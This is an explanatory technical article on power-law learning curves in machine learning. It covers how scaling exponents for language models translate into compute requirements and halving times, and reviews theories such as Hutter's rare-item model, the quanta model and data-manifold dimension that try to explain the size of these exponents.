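# Power-law learning curves and what their exponents imply for the rate of progress in machine learning

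## What a learning-curve exponent is and how it becomes a rate of progress

A learning curve is a plot of a machine-learning model's error against some resource spent on the model, most often the amount of training data. For many kinds of model, the error falls as a power of the resource, so each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. The exponent of the power law determines that percentage. Many of the best-known measurements are of language models, which learn to predict text, and their exponents are small, usually well below one half. When the exponent is small, each further cut of the same proportion takes many times the resources of the one before. The rate of progress also depends on other quantities, including how fast the resources grow and how much a given fall in error is worth, so a small exponent alone does not show that progress must be slow. The exponent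 is also rather hard to determine precisely.

### Loss and its floor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss, or L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured over a large body of text that was not in the training data. Its unit is the nat. A loss of 1.92 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was e^−1.92, or about 15 percent. The loss depends on how the text is split into tokens, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) attaches no fundamental meaning to the constants in its fitted curves, and people mostly compare the exponents.

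No amount of training brings the loss to zero, because nobody can fully predict text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the case of the first token in a sequence: with nothing before it to go on, the best a model can do is to know how common each token is in general. The loss that would remain with unlimited resources is the irreducible loss, E. It is an extrapolation, since no one has trained a model that reached it. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, and the power law applies only to this part. For a resource X, with K and p as positive constants,

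L − E = K / X^p

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into

ln(L − E) = ln K − p ln X

which is a straight line with slope −p when both axes are logarithmic. A tenfold increase in X multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−p wherever on the line one starts. The line is straight only if one subtracts the floor first. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that fitting a line to the raw loss is a different exercise, and that leaving out E can easily make an exponent come out at less than half its proper size.

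Real learning curves follow a power law only over a limited range. With very little data, a model does no better than a best guess, so the curve is flat. With a lot of data, the curve flattens again as the error approaches its floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) therefore treats an exponent as a description of one family of models over the measured range.

### Parameters, data and compute

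Three resources matter for a language model. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For standard language models they obey a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from Kaplan and colleagues' count of the operations needed per token. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this estimate against a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

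The same group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP as the order of magnitude of what one H100, a widely used AI chip, does in an hour. At that rate, training Chinchilla would take roughly 160,000 chip-hours.

Before training Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 smaller models and described their losses with the formula

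L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α is the parameter exponent, β is the data exponent, and A and B are constants. The term A/N^α is the loss added by limited size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters does worse than an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, which takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Their fit gave α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. They urged that future models and training methods try to raise both exponents, which simple theoretical arguments had suggested would be nearer one half.

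Barkeshli and colleagues find that the formula often fits markedly worse than other methods, and they think it has little theoretical support. They grant that it is easy to interpret and useful for working out how to allocate a compute budget. The formula is especially convenient because one can do this calculation by hand.

### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose C is fixed. A bigger model then leaves fewer tokens to train it on, since D = C/(6N). Put that into the formula and the reducible loss depends on N alone:

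L − E = A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Now raise N by one percent. The parameter term falls by about α percent of itself, and because D must shrink by one percent, the data term rises by about β percent of itself. The best N is the one at which the gain and the loss cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Zhao and Ren show that exactly one split satisfies this and that it is the minimum. A model with that split is compute-optimal. To find it, replace D by C/(6N) once more and collect the powers of N:

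N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

Writing k for (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), this gives

N = k (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/k) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

So the optimal model size N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal number of tokens D as C^(α/(α+β)). With the fitted values, N grows roughly as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. When α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The data are close to this case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) refitted the formula under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters and got an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

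Gopher and Chinchilla, trained with similar amounts of compute, illustrate this balance. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit (with unrounded exponents), its parameter term is about 0.05 and its data term about 0.22, so the model was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's terms are about 0.09 and 0.14, which gives a reducible loss of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for Gopher.

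What remains is to find how the reducible loss itself falls with compute. Insert the optimal N and D into the two terms:

A/N^α = A k^−α (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B/D^β = B k^β (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both carry the same power of C, so their sum does too. On the compute-optimal path

L − E = constant × C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This γ is the compute exponent. It is smaller than either α or β because 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. Halving the reducible loss on this path means halving both terms. With α = 0.34, halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters. With β = 0.28, halving the data term takes 12 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes a little over 90 times the compute.

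### From exponent to calendar time

The same reasoning gives the first of the two conversions that turn an exponent into something more tangible. If compute grows by a factor M, the reducible loss shrinks by M^−γ. Set that equal to one half and solve:

halving factor = 2^(1/γ)

The halving factor contains no time. To bring time in, suppose that the compute spent on leading models grows G-fold every year, so that after t years it stands at G^t times its starting value. The reducible loss then stands at G^(−γt) times its own starting value. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives

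halving time = ln 2 / (γ ln G)

A power law in compute becomes an exponential decline in time if compute grows by a constant factor each year. Each halving requires 90 times as much compute as the one before, but at that constant growth rate it takes the same number of years. If G fell from 4 to 2, the halving time would double. If compute instead grew by a fixed amount each year, each halving would eventually take 90 times as long as the last.

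The table uses three values of γ and an illustrative G = 4. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is 0.05, and 0.154 follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded α and β. The third value, 0.178, comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refits part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data.

| γ | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Halving factor | Halving time at G = 4 | Compute for a tenfold cut | Time for a tenfold cut at G = 4 |
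|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (whole loss, no floor) | 11% | about 1,000,000 | 10 years | 10^20 times | 33 years |
| 0.154 (reducible loss) | 30% | about 90 | 3.2 years | 3.1 million times | 10.8 years |
| 0.178 (reducible loss) | 34% | about 49 | 2.8 years | 415,000 times | 9.3 years |

The top row can't be compared directly with the other two. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, so 0.05 describes the whole loss, including E. They acknowledged that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

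Fitting a power law without a floor gives a lower exponent because it measures the slope of the whole loss, including the part that can't be reduced. If the reducible loss falls with exponent γ, the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is γ multiplied by the reducible share, (L − E)/L. When that share is a third, an exponent of 0.154 looks like 0.05. For a model like Chinchilla, where the share is about an eighth, it would look like 0.02. Pearce and Song name the missing floor as one cause of Kaplan and colleagues' low figure, along with the small size of the models and the exclusion of some parameters from the count.

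The "million-fold" figure also assumes a halving of the loss that may be impossible. Halving a total loss of 3 nats means reaching 1.5, which is below the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, so under their formula no amount of compute would achieve it.

In the other two rows, halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by much less than half. Chinchilla's fitted loss is about 1.92, of which 0.23 is reducible. Ninety times the compute, split optimally, would lower the total by 6 percent, to roughly 1.81, and raise the average probability of the right token from about 15 to 16 percent.

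### Why small errors in the exponent matter

The values 0.154 and 0.178 differ by only about 16 percent, but they imply very different compute requirements for large cuts in loss. Cutting the reducible loss by a factor r takes r^(1/γ) times as much compute, so the effect of an error in γ grows with the size of the cut. For a halving, the two values give 90 and 49 times as much compute, a ratio of 1.8. For a tenfold cut, they give 3.1 million and 415,000 times as much, a ratio of 7.5. Near γ = 0.154, each one percent error in γ changes the compute estimate by about 4.5 percent for a halving and 15 percent for a tenfold cut.

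The disagreement is smaller when measured in years. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 7.5-fold difference in compute adds about a year and a half to a wait of roughly ten years. An error large enough to ruin a budget may therefore do only modest harm to a forecast, provided that compute keeps growing.

The floor is another source of error. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit has a faster exponent but also a higher floor, 1.82 against 1.69, so it leaves less loss to remove. At Chinchilla's size, the reducible loss is about 0.16 in their fit and 0.23 in the original. The parameters in a fit offset one another, so combining γ from one fit with E from another gives a meaningless result. Zhao and Ren add that uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast steadily less certain the farther it is from the measured range, in addition to any uncertainty about the floor.

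### What stands between an exponent and progress

Even if γ were known exactly, calculating a rate of progress would also require knowing how fast the inputs grow, how much improved methods reduce the inputs needed, and how useful a lower loss is.

The halving time depends on G, the growth of inputs, but the exponent γ holds only if parameters and data both grow along the optimal path. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, each halving takes 12 times as many tokens, so starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, the next two halvings would need about 17 trillion and then 200 trillion. If text ran out, extra compute could still shrink the parameter term, but the data term would stay constant and act as a second floor on the loss.

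Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss. If they reduce it by a factor of h each year, effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grows by a factor of Gh each year, and the halving time becomes ln 2 / (γ ln(Gh)). With G = 4 and an illustrative h of 2, the halving time at γ = 0.154 falls from 3.2 years to 2.2, even though the exponent is unchanged.

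Some improvements do change the exponent, such as a better split of compute between model size N and training data D. For a tenfold increase in budget, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Under that rule D grows as C^0.27, so the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula falls only as C to the power −0.27 × 0.28, an exponent of about 0.08. This slow term comes to dominate the reducible loss as budgets grow. Splitting the same budget optimally restores the exponent to 0.154. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for the compute that this rebalancing saves. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla, for example, lowered the fitted reducible loss by about 17 percent, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly three times the compute on the optimal path.

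The value of a lower loss is the hardest part to put into a formula, because nobody wants a low loss for its own sake. The fitted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.05 nats, or about 2 percent. Yet on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.5 percent for Chinchilla, more than 7 points above Gopher. Zhao and Ren describe one way small gains can have large effects. If a task takes 20 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in 36 percent.

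## Hutter's theory: power laws from rare items in the data

The data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for language models, 0.28, is smaller than classical statistics would suggest. If a model has one parameter, the bias of a coin, and estimates it from n tosses, the error is typically proportional to 1/√n. A loss proportional to this error falls as n^−1/2, while one that grows with the square of the error, as cross-entropy does near its minimum, falls as n^−1. The same reasoning applies to practically any model with a fixed number of parameters once the data outnumber them, so the exponent should be one half or one.

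In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter of DeepMind conjectured that this mismatch arises because exponents below one half require data of unbounded complexity, which no model with finitely many parameters could fully capture. He then built the simplest model he could think of with unbounded complexity and worked out its learning curves.

### A learner that only memorizes

The model assumes an infinite list of distinct items, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as words that a program has to sort into categories. Item i comes up with probability θ_i, independently each time, and always has the same label. The learner stores every labeled item it encounters and recalls the label correctly if the item comes up again. It makes an error on every new item because it never generalizes from one item to another.

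Suppose the learner has seen n examples. It gets the next one wrong if that example is item i, which has probability θ_i, and none of the earlier examples was item i, which has probability (1 − θ_i)^n. Adding up over all items gives the expected error:

expected error = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Here n corresponds to D. The error can get arbitrarily close to zero because the labels are never ambiguous. Letting the learner guess among K labels would multiply the sum by 1 − 1/K, and most other loss functions also change only the constant factor. The statistician Anne Chao studied an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

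The shape of the curve depends only on how common the items are. If there are m equally likely items, the expected error after n examples is (1 − 1/m)^n, or about e^(−n/m). This decays exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. With ten items, the expected error is 35 percent after 10 examples and half a percent after 50.

When the items differ in frequency, each one's contribution to the expected error still decays exponentially, but at its own rate. After n examples, an item with probability θ contributes roughly θe^(−nθ), which is largest when θ = 1/n. When n = 1,000, an item with a probability of 1 in 100 has almost certainly been memorized, and adds only 0.0000004. An item with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is probably still new, but is so rare that it adds only 0.00001. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.00037. As n grows, the peak moves to rarer items, and if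 there are infinitely many items, there are always rarer ones left to learn.

Many kinds of data roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^−(1+z), with z above 0. The learner has probably seen the items more common than 1/n, which are those up to a rank of about n^(1/(1+z)). The items beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^−z. Putting the first expression in for k gives

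expected error ≈ constant × n^−β, with β = z/(1+z)

So a power law in the data produces a power law in the learning curve, and β can take any value between 0 and 1. Hutter's fuller calculation also gives the constant, which is between 0.89 and 1.21 for z up to 1.

The number of examples needed to halve the error depends heavily on z. With z = 1, β is 0.5, and halving the error takes 4 times as many examples. With z = 0.1, β is 1/11, or 0.091, and halving the error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as many. After 10,000 examples, a learner is wrong 0.9 percent of the time if z = 1 and 51 percent of the time if z = 0.1. Halving those rates takes a total of 40,000 examples in the first case and about 20 million in the second.

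Learning is so slow in the second case because the many very rare items together contribute more error than those near the 1/n peak. By the same formula, about 84 percent of the error at z = 0.1 comes from items more than ten times rarer than 1/n. The learner would still miss most of these items with ten times the data.

In an exponential distribution, by contrast, each item is rarer than the last by a constant factor. The probabilities of all the items rarer than 1/n then add up to only a small multiple of 1/n, so the error falls as 1/n.

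| How common the items are | Expected error after n examples | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| m items, equally common | e^(−n/m) | about 0.69m more examples |
| Exponential distribution | proportional to 1/n | 2 times as many |
| Zipf, z = 1 | 0.886 × n^−0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Zipf, z = 0.1 | 1.177 × n^−0.091 | 2,048 times as many |

Even if the distribution is steeper than exponential, the error is still of the order of 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes n, as long as infinitely many items can occur. Hutter acknowledges that power laws are universal in this weak sense, but the exponent is then mostly one, which doesn't help explain the small exponents that people observe.

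### Noise and a test on real text

These formulas describe an average over many runs. In a single run, each prediction is either right or wrong, so the curve is barely visible. If the expected error is 1 percent, the standard deviation of one prediction is about 10 percent, ten times as large. Estimating that error to within a tenth of its value would take nearly 10,000 runs, and later points on the curve would take more.

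Hutter shows that the running average, meaning the share of errors among all predictions so far, is much less noisy. For Zipf data it falls with the same exponent β, and its noise relative to its mean shrinks as n^(−1/(2+2z)). A single run therefore gives a good curve, which becomes excellent from about 500 examples. Language-model researchers usually score each model on a large test set, which also averages out the randomness of the next item, but not the randomness of which items were in the training data.

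The theory fits artificial data almost perfectly. Power laws fitted to the expected error for z = 1 and z = 0.1 had exponents close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091, and the fit was poor only for the first few examples. This checks the approximations in the algebra, but not whether the theory describes real data.

For real data, Hutter used the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for testing compression programs. In ordinary text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, which corresponds to z near 0. More than half of the distinct words in the sample occurred only once. The learning curve for classifying these words followed a power law reasonably well at first. Hutter fitted a power law to the first 1,000 examples, but at larger n the true error fell faster than the extrapolated line.

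The late departure occurs because a finite text contains finitely many words. The learner eventually runs out of new ones, and the error then decays exponentially. The experiment can't confirm the relation between z and β, because at z = 0 the formula gives β = 0, meaning no learning, and the probabilities of an infinite list would not add up to a finite number. It does show that a mixture of finitely many exponentials can look like a power law over a moderate range.

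Real labels are also ambiguous, since the same few words can have several continuations. In that case the learner has to estimate how often each label occurs, and one sighting of an item no longer settles the matter. For cross-entropy or squared error, Hutter argues that the loss should have three parts:

loss = floor + constant × n^−1 + constant × n^−β

The floor is the ambiguity in the data. The n^−1 term is the classical error in estimating parameters, and would be n^−1/2 for a loss proportional to the size of the error. The last term, the Zipf term, is the effect of rare items. Hutter verified this for two labels and squared error. An item seen k times has an estimation error proportional to 1/k, and averaging over all items gives a term proportional to the running average from the noiseless case, which has exponent β. Noise therefore doesn't change the exponent. When β is below one,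 the classical term shrinks faster than the Zipf term and soon becomes negligible. The floor and the Zipf term together have the same form as the data part of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E + B/D^β.

Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he believed it captured a true reason for the observed scaling with data. He did not know whether β = z/(1+z) holds outside the model. He left out model size and compute, and his learner can't generalize. Images and long passages almost never repeat exactly. One could group similar inputs into cells and treat each cell as an item, but a real learner would probably use finer cells as data accumulated, which would change the exponent.

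### From data to model size

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size by replacing items with skills. They call each skill a quantum, which is a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, that a network either has or lacks. They assume that the k-th most used skill helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(1+z), and that networks learn the most used skills first. Summing these fractions over the skills that a network still lacks after learning the first q gives a reducible loss proportional to q^−z.

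If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, q is proportional to N and the parameter exponent α is z. For data, suppose a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. With D examples, the rarest skill that meets this threshold has rank q proportional to D^(1/(1+z)), so the data exponent is again β = z/(1+z). In Hutter's model the threshold is one example. A higher threshold gives the same exponent with less noise.

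Substituting these two exponents into the formula from the previous section, γ = αβ/(α+β), gives a compute exponent of z/(2+z). A single property of the data would then determine all three exponents.

To test whether real networks could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with z = 0.4. Each subtask asked whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained small networks with 10 to 500 hidden units on up to 5 million examples. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly and broadly followed the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data, though the curve for parameters was noisier. So a smooth power law can be an average over many abrupt gains, at least when the data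 is designed to have separate subtasks.

A network can also store its knowledge in one shared matrix instead of separate slots. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) studied a memory of this kind, which is related to the inner layers of language models. Each item and each label has a vector of length d, and the d × d matrix stores the pairings as a weighted sum. To recall a label, the system multiplies the matrix by the item's vector and picks the label whose vector best matches the result. When d is too small, the stored pairings interfere with one another.

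*A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes this as a version of Hutter's model with finite memory. Its error is roughly

n^(−z/(1+z)) + d^−c

The first term is Hutter's and gives the error from items that never appeared in training. The second is the error from limited capacity, and c depends on how strongly the learner weights common items relative to rare ones. Since the matrix has d² entries, the parameter exponent is c/2. In this model, the exponent for size therefore depends on both the learning method and the data. *A Tale of Tails* also covers training on synthetic data that lack the rarest items, where the error levels off no matter how much of that data is added.

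The quanta model also leaves out some interactions between parameters and data. It assumes that each sets a separate limit on the number of skills a network can learn, and that the network learns as many as the lower limit allows. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore lets parameters and unique data jointly determine how many skills a network learns, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unique text is available to train it.

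### Comparing the exponents with language models

In the quanta model, α = z and β = z/(1+z), so β should equal α/(1+α), which can be checked without knowing z. Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 gives β = 0.25, fairly close to their fitted 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076 gives 0.07, compared with a measured 0.095. Both predictions are too low. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern for training steps, in which the quanta model can predict the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another and the two exponents are equal. Neither model can account for data with z = 0, where both give a parameter exponent of zero.

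A more direct test would measure how often language models use each skill. Michaud and colleagues tried this with Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Across six models, the mean loss fell as N^−0.083, so the frequencies of skills should fall as rank to the power −1.083. To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing numbered sequences. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes of the groups fell as rank to the power of about −1.24.

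They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many alternatives. An exponent of −1.24 means z = 0.24, and an error of 0.2 either way allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about 5 times the parameters if z is 0.44, and more than 30 million times if z is 0.04. The expected value is also doubtful, because the 0.083 comes from a fit without a floor and is probably too low.

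The assumption of separate skills is uncertain. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of only one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens relies on many skills at once, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Skills may also depend on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which models learn them. Work reviewed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that language models master component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

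Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gets from Zipf's law to learning curves without assuming anything about how networks store skills. He had earlier described a random source of text, the Santa Fe process, that Hutter later arrived at independently. Each token in it names an item and states a fixed fact about that item. The argument has three steps:

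1. If items follow a Zipf distribution, the number of distinct items in a text of t tokens grows as t^b, with b = 1/(1+z). This is Heaps' law.
2. Each new item brings a fact that nobody could have predicted, so the information in the text includes a part that also grows as t^b. This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. The unpredictable information per additional token is the slope of that curve, which is proportional to t^(b−1). No model trained on t tokens can do better.

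The data exponent can therefore be at most 1 − b, or z/(1+z). A similar argument limits the parameter exponent to (1 − b)/b, or z. The last step applies to a much wider class of sources than Hutter's, including some whose statistics change over time, but it gives only an upper limit on each exponent.

Compression experiments on texts of up to billions of words, in many languages and scripts, found b to be about 0.8. That would limit the data exponent to 0.2 and the parameter exponent to 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are well below these limits, but Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 and 0.34 are above them. If those are right, either b is at most 0.72 or the theorem's conditions fail for language models. Dębowski notes that the compression experiments used far less text than today's models are trained on, and that measured exponents differ so widely between studies that no theory of this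 kind is likely to explain them all.

Measuring z directly is no easier, because estimates from word counts disagree and nobody knows whether words are the right items to count. Word rankings give a z close to 0, while vocabulary growth in novel-length texts gives a b of about 0.8, or z = 0.25.

### What a power law reveals about its cause

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives Hutter's formula from a general model of experience. A learner (a person, a factory or a neural network) meets situations at random, and its skill is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. The learning curve is exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law with exponent z/(1+z) if they are Zipf-distributed. Novikov reports that researchers independently obtained the same exponent from studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. He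 concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner.

His model also allows forgetting. If a learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up and forgets it with probability u, its skill levels off at w/(w+u). A learning curve can therefore have a floor even when the data contains no noise.

If the environment determines the exponent, people who assemble training data can change it. In Novikov's example, a system will face four situations, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. With only two training examples, it's better to draw examples in those proportions, which gives an expected skill of 57.5 percent, against 43.8 percent if all four situations are equally likely. With 20 examples, equal shares are better, at 99.7 percent against 97.6. The more training examples there are, the more it helps to show rare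 situations more often than they will occur in use. But this requires knowing what the rare situations are, and the model assumes that practice on one situation never helps with another.

Power laws can also arise when one averages over many learners that improve exponentially at different rates, or when training corrects some components of a network's error much faster than others. In the same paper, Novikov shows that curves from all three sources can have the same form, and argues that one therefore can't infer how the learner works from the curve. His argument also weakens his own claim about the environment, since a power law doesn't prove that the situations were Zipf-distributed either. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) likewise concludes that similar-looking power laws can come from different statistical or computational limits.

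Telling the causes apart requires changing the frequencies in the data and checking whether the exponent changes with them. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) did this in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, using artificial data from a random grammar. The grammar expands a class label into a group of symbols, each of those into another group, and so on down to the visible tokens. At one level, they gave the expansion rules Zipf-distributed frequencies and varied z.

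When deep networks had to recover the class label, the error eventually fell with exponent z/(1+z), as in Hutter's model. Memorizing whole inputs could not explain this, because any particular long sequence is far too unlikely to recur. The power law appeared only when the training set was well past a certain size, which was 625 examples for a two-level grammar with 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, and 10,000 for one with 100 of each. An observer could have learned little about the final exponent from a curve measured on less data.

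When the task was to predict the next token, as language models do, the result depended on the number of levels in the grammar. With one level, the network only had to memorize combinations, and the exponent was again z/(1+z). With four levels, changing z altered the details of the curve and its floor, but not its overall slope. The slope stayed the same even when each symbol at the lowest hidden level had only one rule, which left no rare rules to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the slope to the hierarchy, because more data lets a network detect correlations between more distant tokens and so work out more levels of the grammar.

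## Other theories of what sets the exponent

In Hutter's theory, the data exponent β = z/(1+z) depends only on how common the items in the data are. Other theories derive it from the geometry of the data, from how quickly the relationship between words weakens with distance, or from the function that language models use to produce probabilities. These theories differ widely in their predictions for text and their implications for raising β.

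### The dimension of the data

A photograph with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, for example as an object turns or the light changes. The number of independent ways is the intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a trained network maps its data onto a d-dimensional surface and divides the surface into small regions, whose number is proportional to N. The exponent then follows from an argument about filling a space with cubes:

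1. Cut a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into N smaller cubes. Each has sides of length s = N^(−1/d).
2. Inside each small cube, replace the function that the network has to learn with a linear one. If the function is smooth, the error is proportional to s².
3. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

With a constant value in each cube instead of a linear function, the exponent would be 2/d. The linear case matters because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the network as a whole is linear in pieces. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error, so

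α ≈ 4/d

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters, which is 4 times at d = 8 and about 1,000 times at d = 40. The theory could also explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. Doubling the resolution takes 2^d times the parameters, so when d is large, a network can grow by many orders of magnitude before it resolves the surface finely.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data. A "teacher" network with random weights turned 2 to 19 inputs into an output, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. They measured d separately by comparing the distances from each of the students' internal activation vectors to its nearest neighbors, since these distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The measured d was close to 4/α.

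The formula gives only a minimum for α, because functions with a simple structure are easier to approximate. When student networks learned the sum of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the surface had about eight dimensions, but the exponent matched the six-input part alone, because the network could learn the two parts separately and the harder one determined the rate.

For small image classifiers, 4/α also matched d quite well. For language, Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That is consistent with 4/α as a minimum for d but far from it as an estimate, and their method for measuring d is unreliable above about 20. The mismatch is larger with Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34, which implies a d of about 12. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens,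 the measured dimension was about 7, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension.

### Scarce and plentiful resources

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to data. If D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). For piecewise linear networks, this again gives β ≈ 4/d. They call this the resolution-limited case, and it applies when the network has ample parameters but little data.

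When data is plentiful and parameters are scarce, more data can only reduce the classical error in estimating parameters, so the loss approaches the limit for that model size with an exponent of one:

L(N, D) − L(N, ∞) ∝ 1/D

This is the variance-limited case. A similar argument applies to very wide networks trained on little data, whose loss approaches its limit as 1/width. Bahri and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on far more than 1,000 examples, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. As predicted, the exponents were close to one for a variety of datasets, architectures and loss functions.

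*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, a 2024 analysis of linear models, finds that the two cases occur together, with the scarce resource always having the resolution-limited exponent and the plentiful one the variance-limited exponent. So an exponent near one may only mean that someone is adding more of a resource that is already plentiful. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't include this distinction, since its data term has the same β at every model size.

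*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), for instance, fits an α of about 1 and a β of about 0.54 to a family of chemistry models. It concludes that data is the bottleneck and that d is at least about 7.4. It calculates d from the formula, so the value does not test the theory.

Theories of kernel methods, which are linear models with fixed features, give similar results. They split the function to be learned into patterns, whose decreasing strengths form the spectrum of the kernel. If the i-th pattern has strength i^−(1+a), and a model with D examples can learn roughly the first D patterns, the strengths of the rest add up to about D^−a. Both α and β then equal a. The strengths fall faster when the kernel is smoother and the data has lower dimension, which connects the spectrum to the geometry of the data. But language models learn their features during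 training, so the spectrum of a fixed kernel may explain little about their exponents.

### How far back a model can look

The experiments with artificial grammars in the previous section suggested another explanation for learning curves on text, that more data lets a network use more distant tokens. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula for β with no adjustable parameters. The formula assumes that only data is scarce and requires two measurements of the text.

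One is the next-token entropy, H_n, which is the uncertainty that remains about a token when one knows the n tokens before it. The theory assumes that H_n approaches its limit as n^−η. The other is the correlation between tokens n places apart, meaning how far the frequencies of such pairs differ from what chance would produce. The strongest pattern in these differences weakens as n^−κ. The argument then has three steps:

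1. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have a random error proportional to 1/√D.
2. A correlation stands out from this noise only if n^−κ is larger than roughly 1/√D. The model can therefore use tokens up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2κ)), which is its prediction horizon.
3. The reducible loss is roughly the uncertainty that tokens beyond the horizon would have removed. It is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −η.

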